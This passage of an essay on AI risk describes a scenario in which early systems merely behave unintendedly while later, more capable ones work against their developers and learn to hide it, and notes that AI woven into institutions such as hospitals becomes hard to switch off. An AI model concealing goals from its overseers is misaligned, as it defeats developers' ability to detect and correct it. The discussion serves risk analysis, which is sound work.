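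Developers may also draw the wrong lessons from early failures. In the scenario, the first systems merely behave in ways their developers didn't intend, while later ones work against them. Methods that fix the first problem might only teach a more capable system to hide the second.

The slow spread of AI through embedded systems, in the wide sense, also carries a risk, because the AI can become hard to remove. A hospital that finds a serious fault in its first year of using AI can go back to its old procedures. After ten years it may no longer have the staff who knew them, and turning the AI off could harm patients too.
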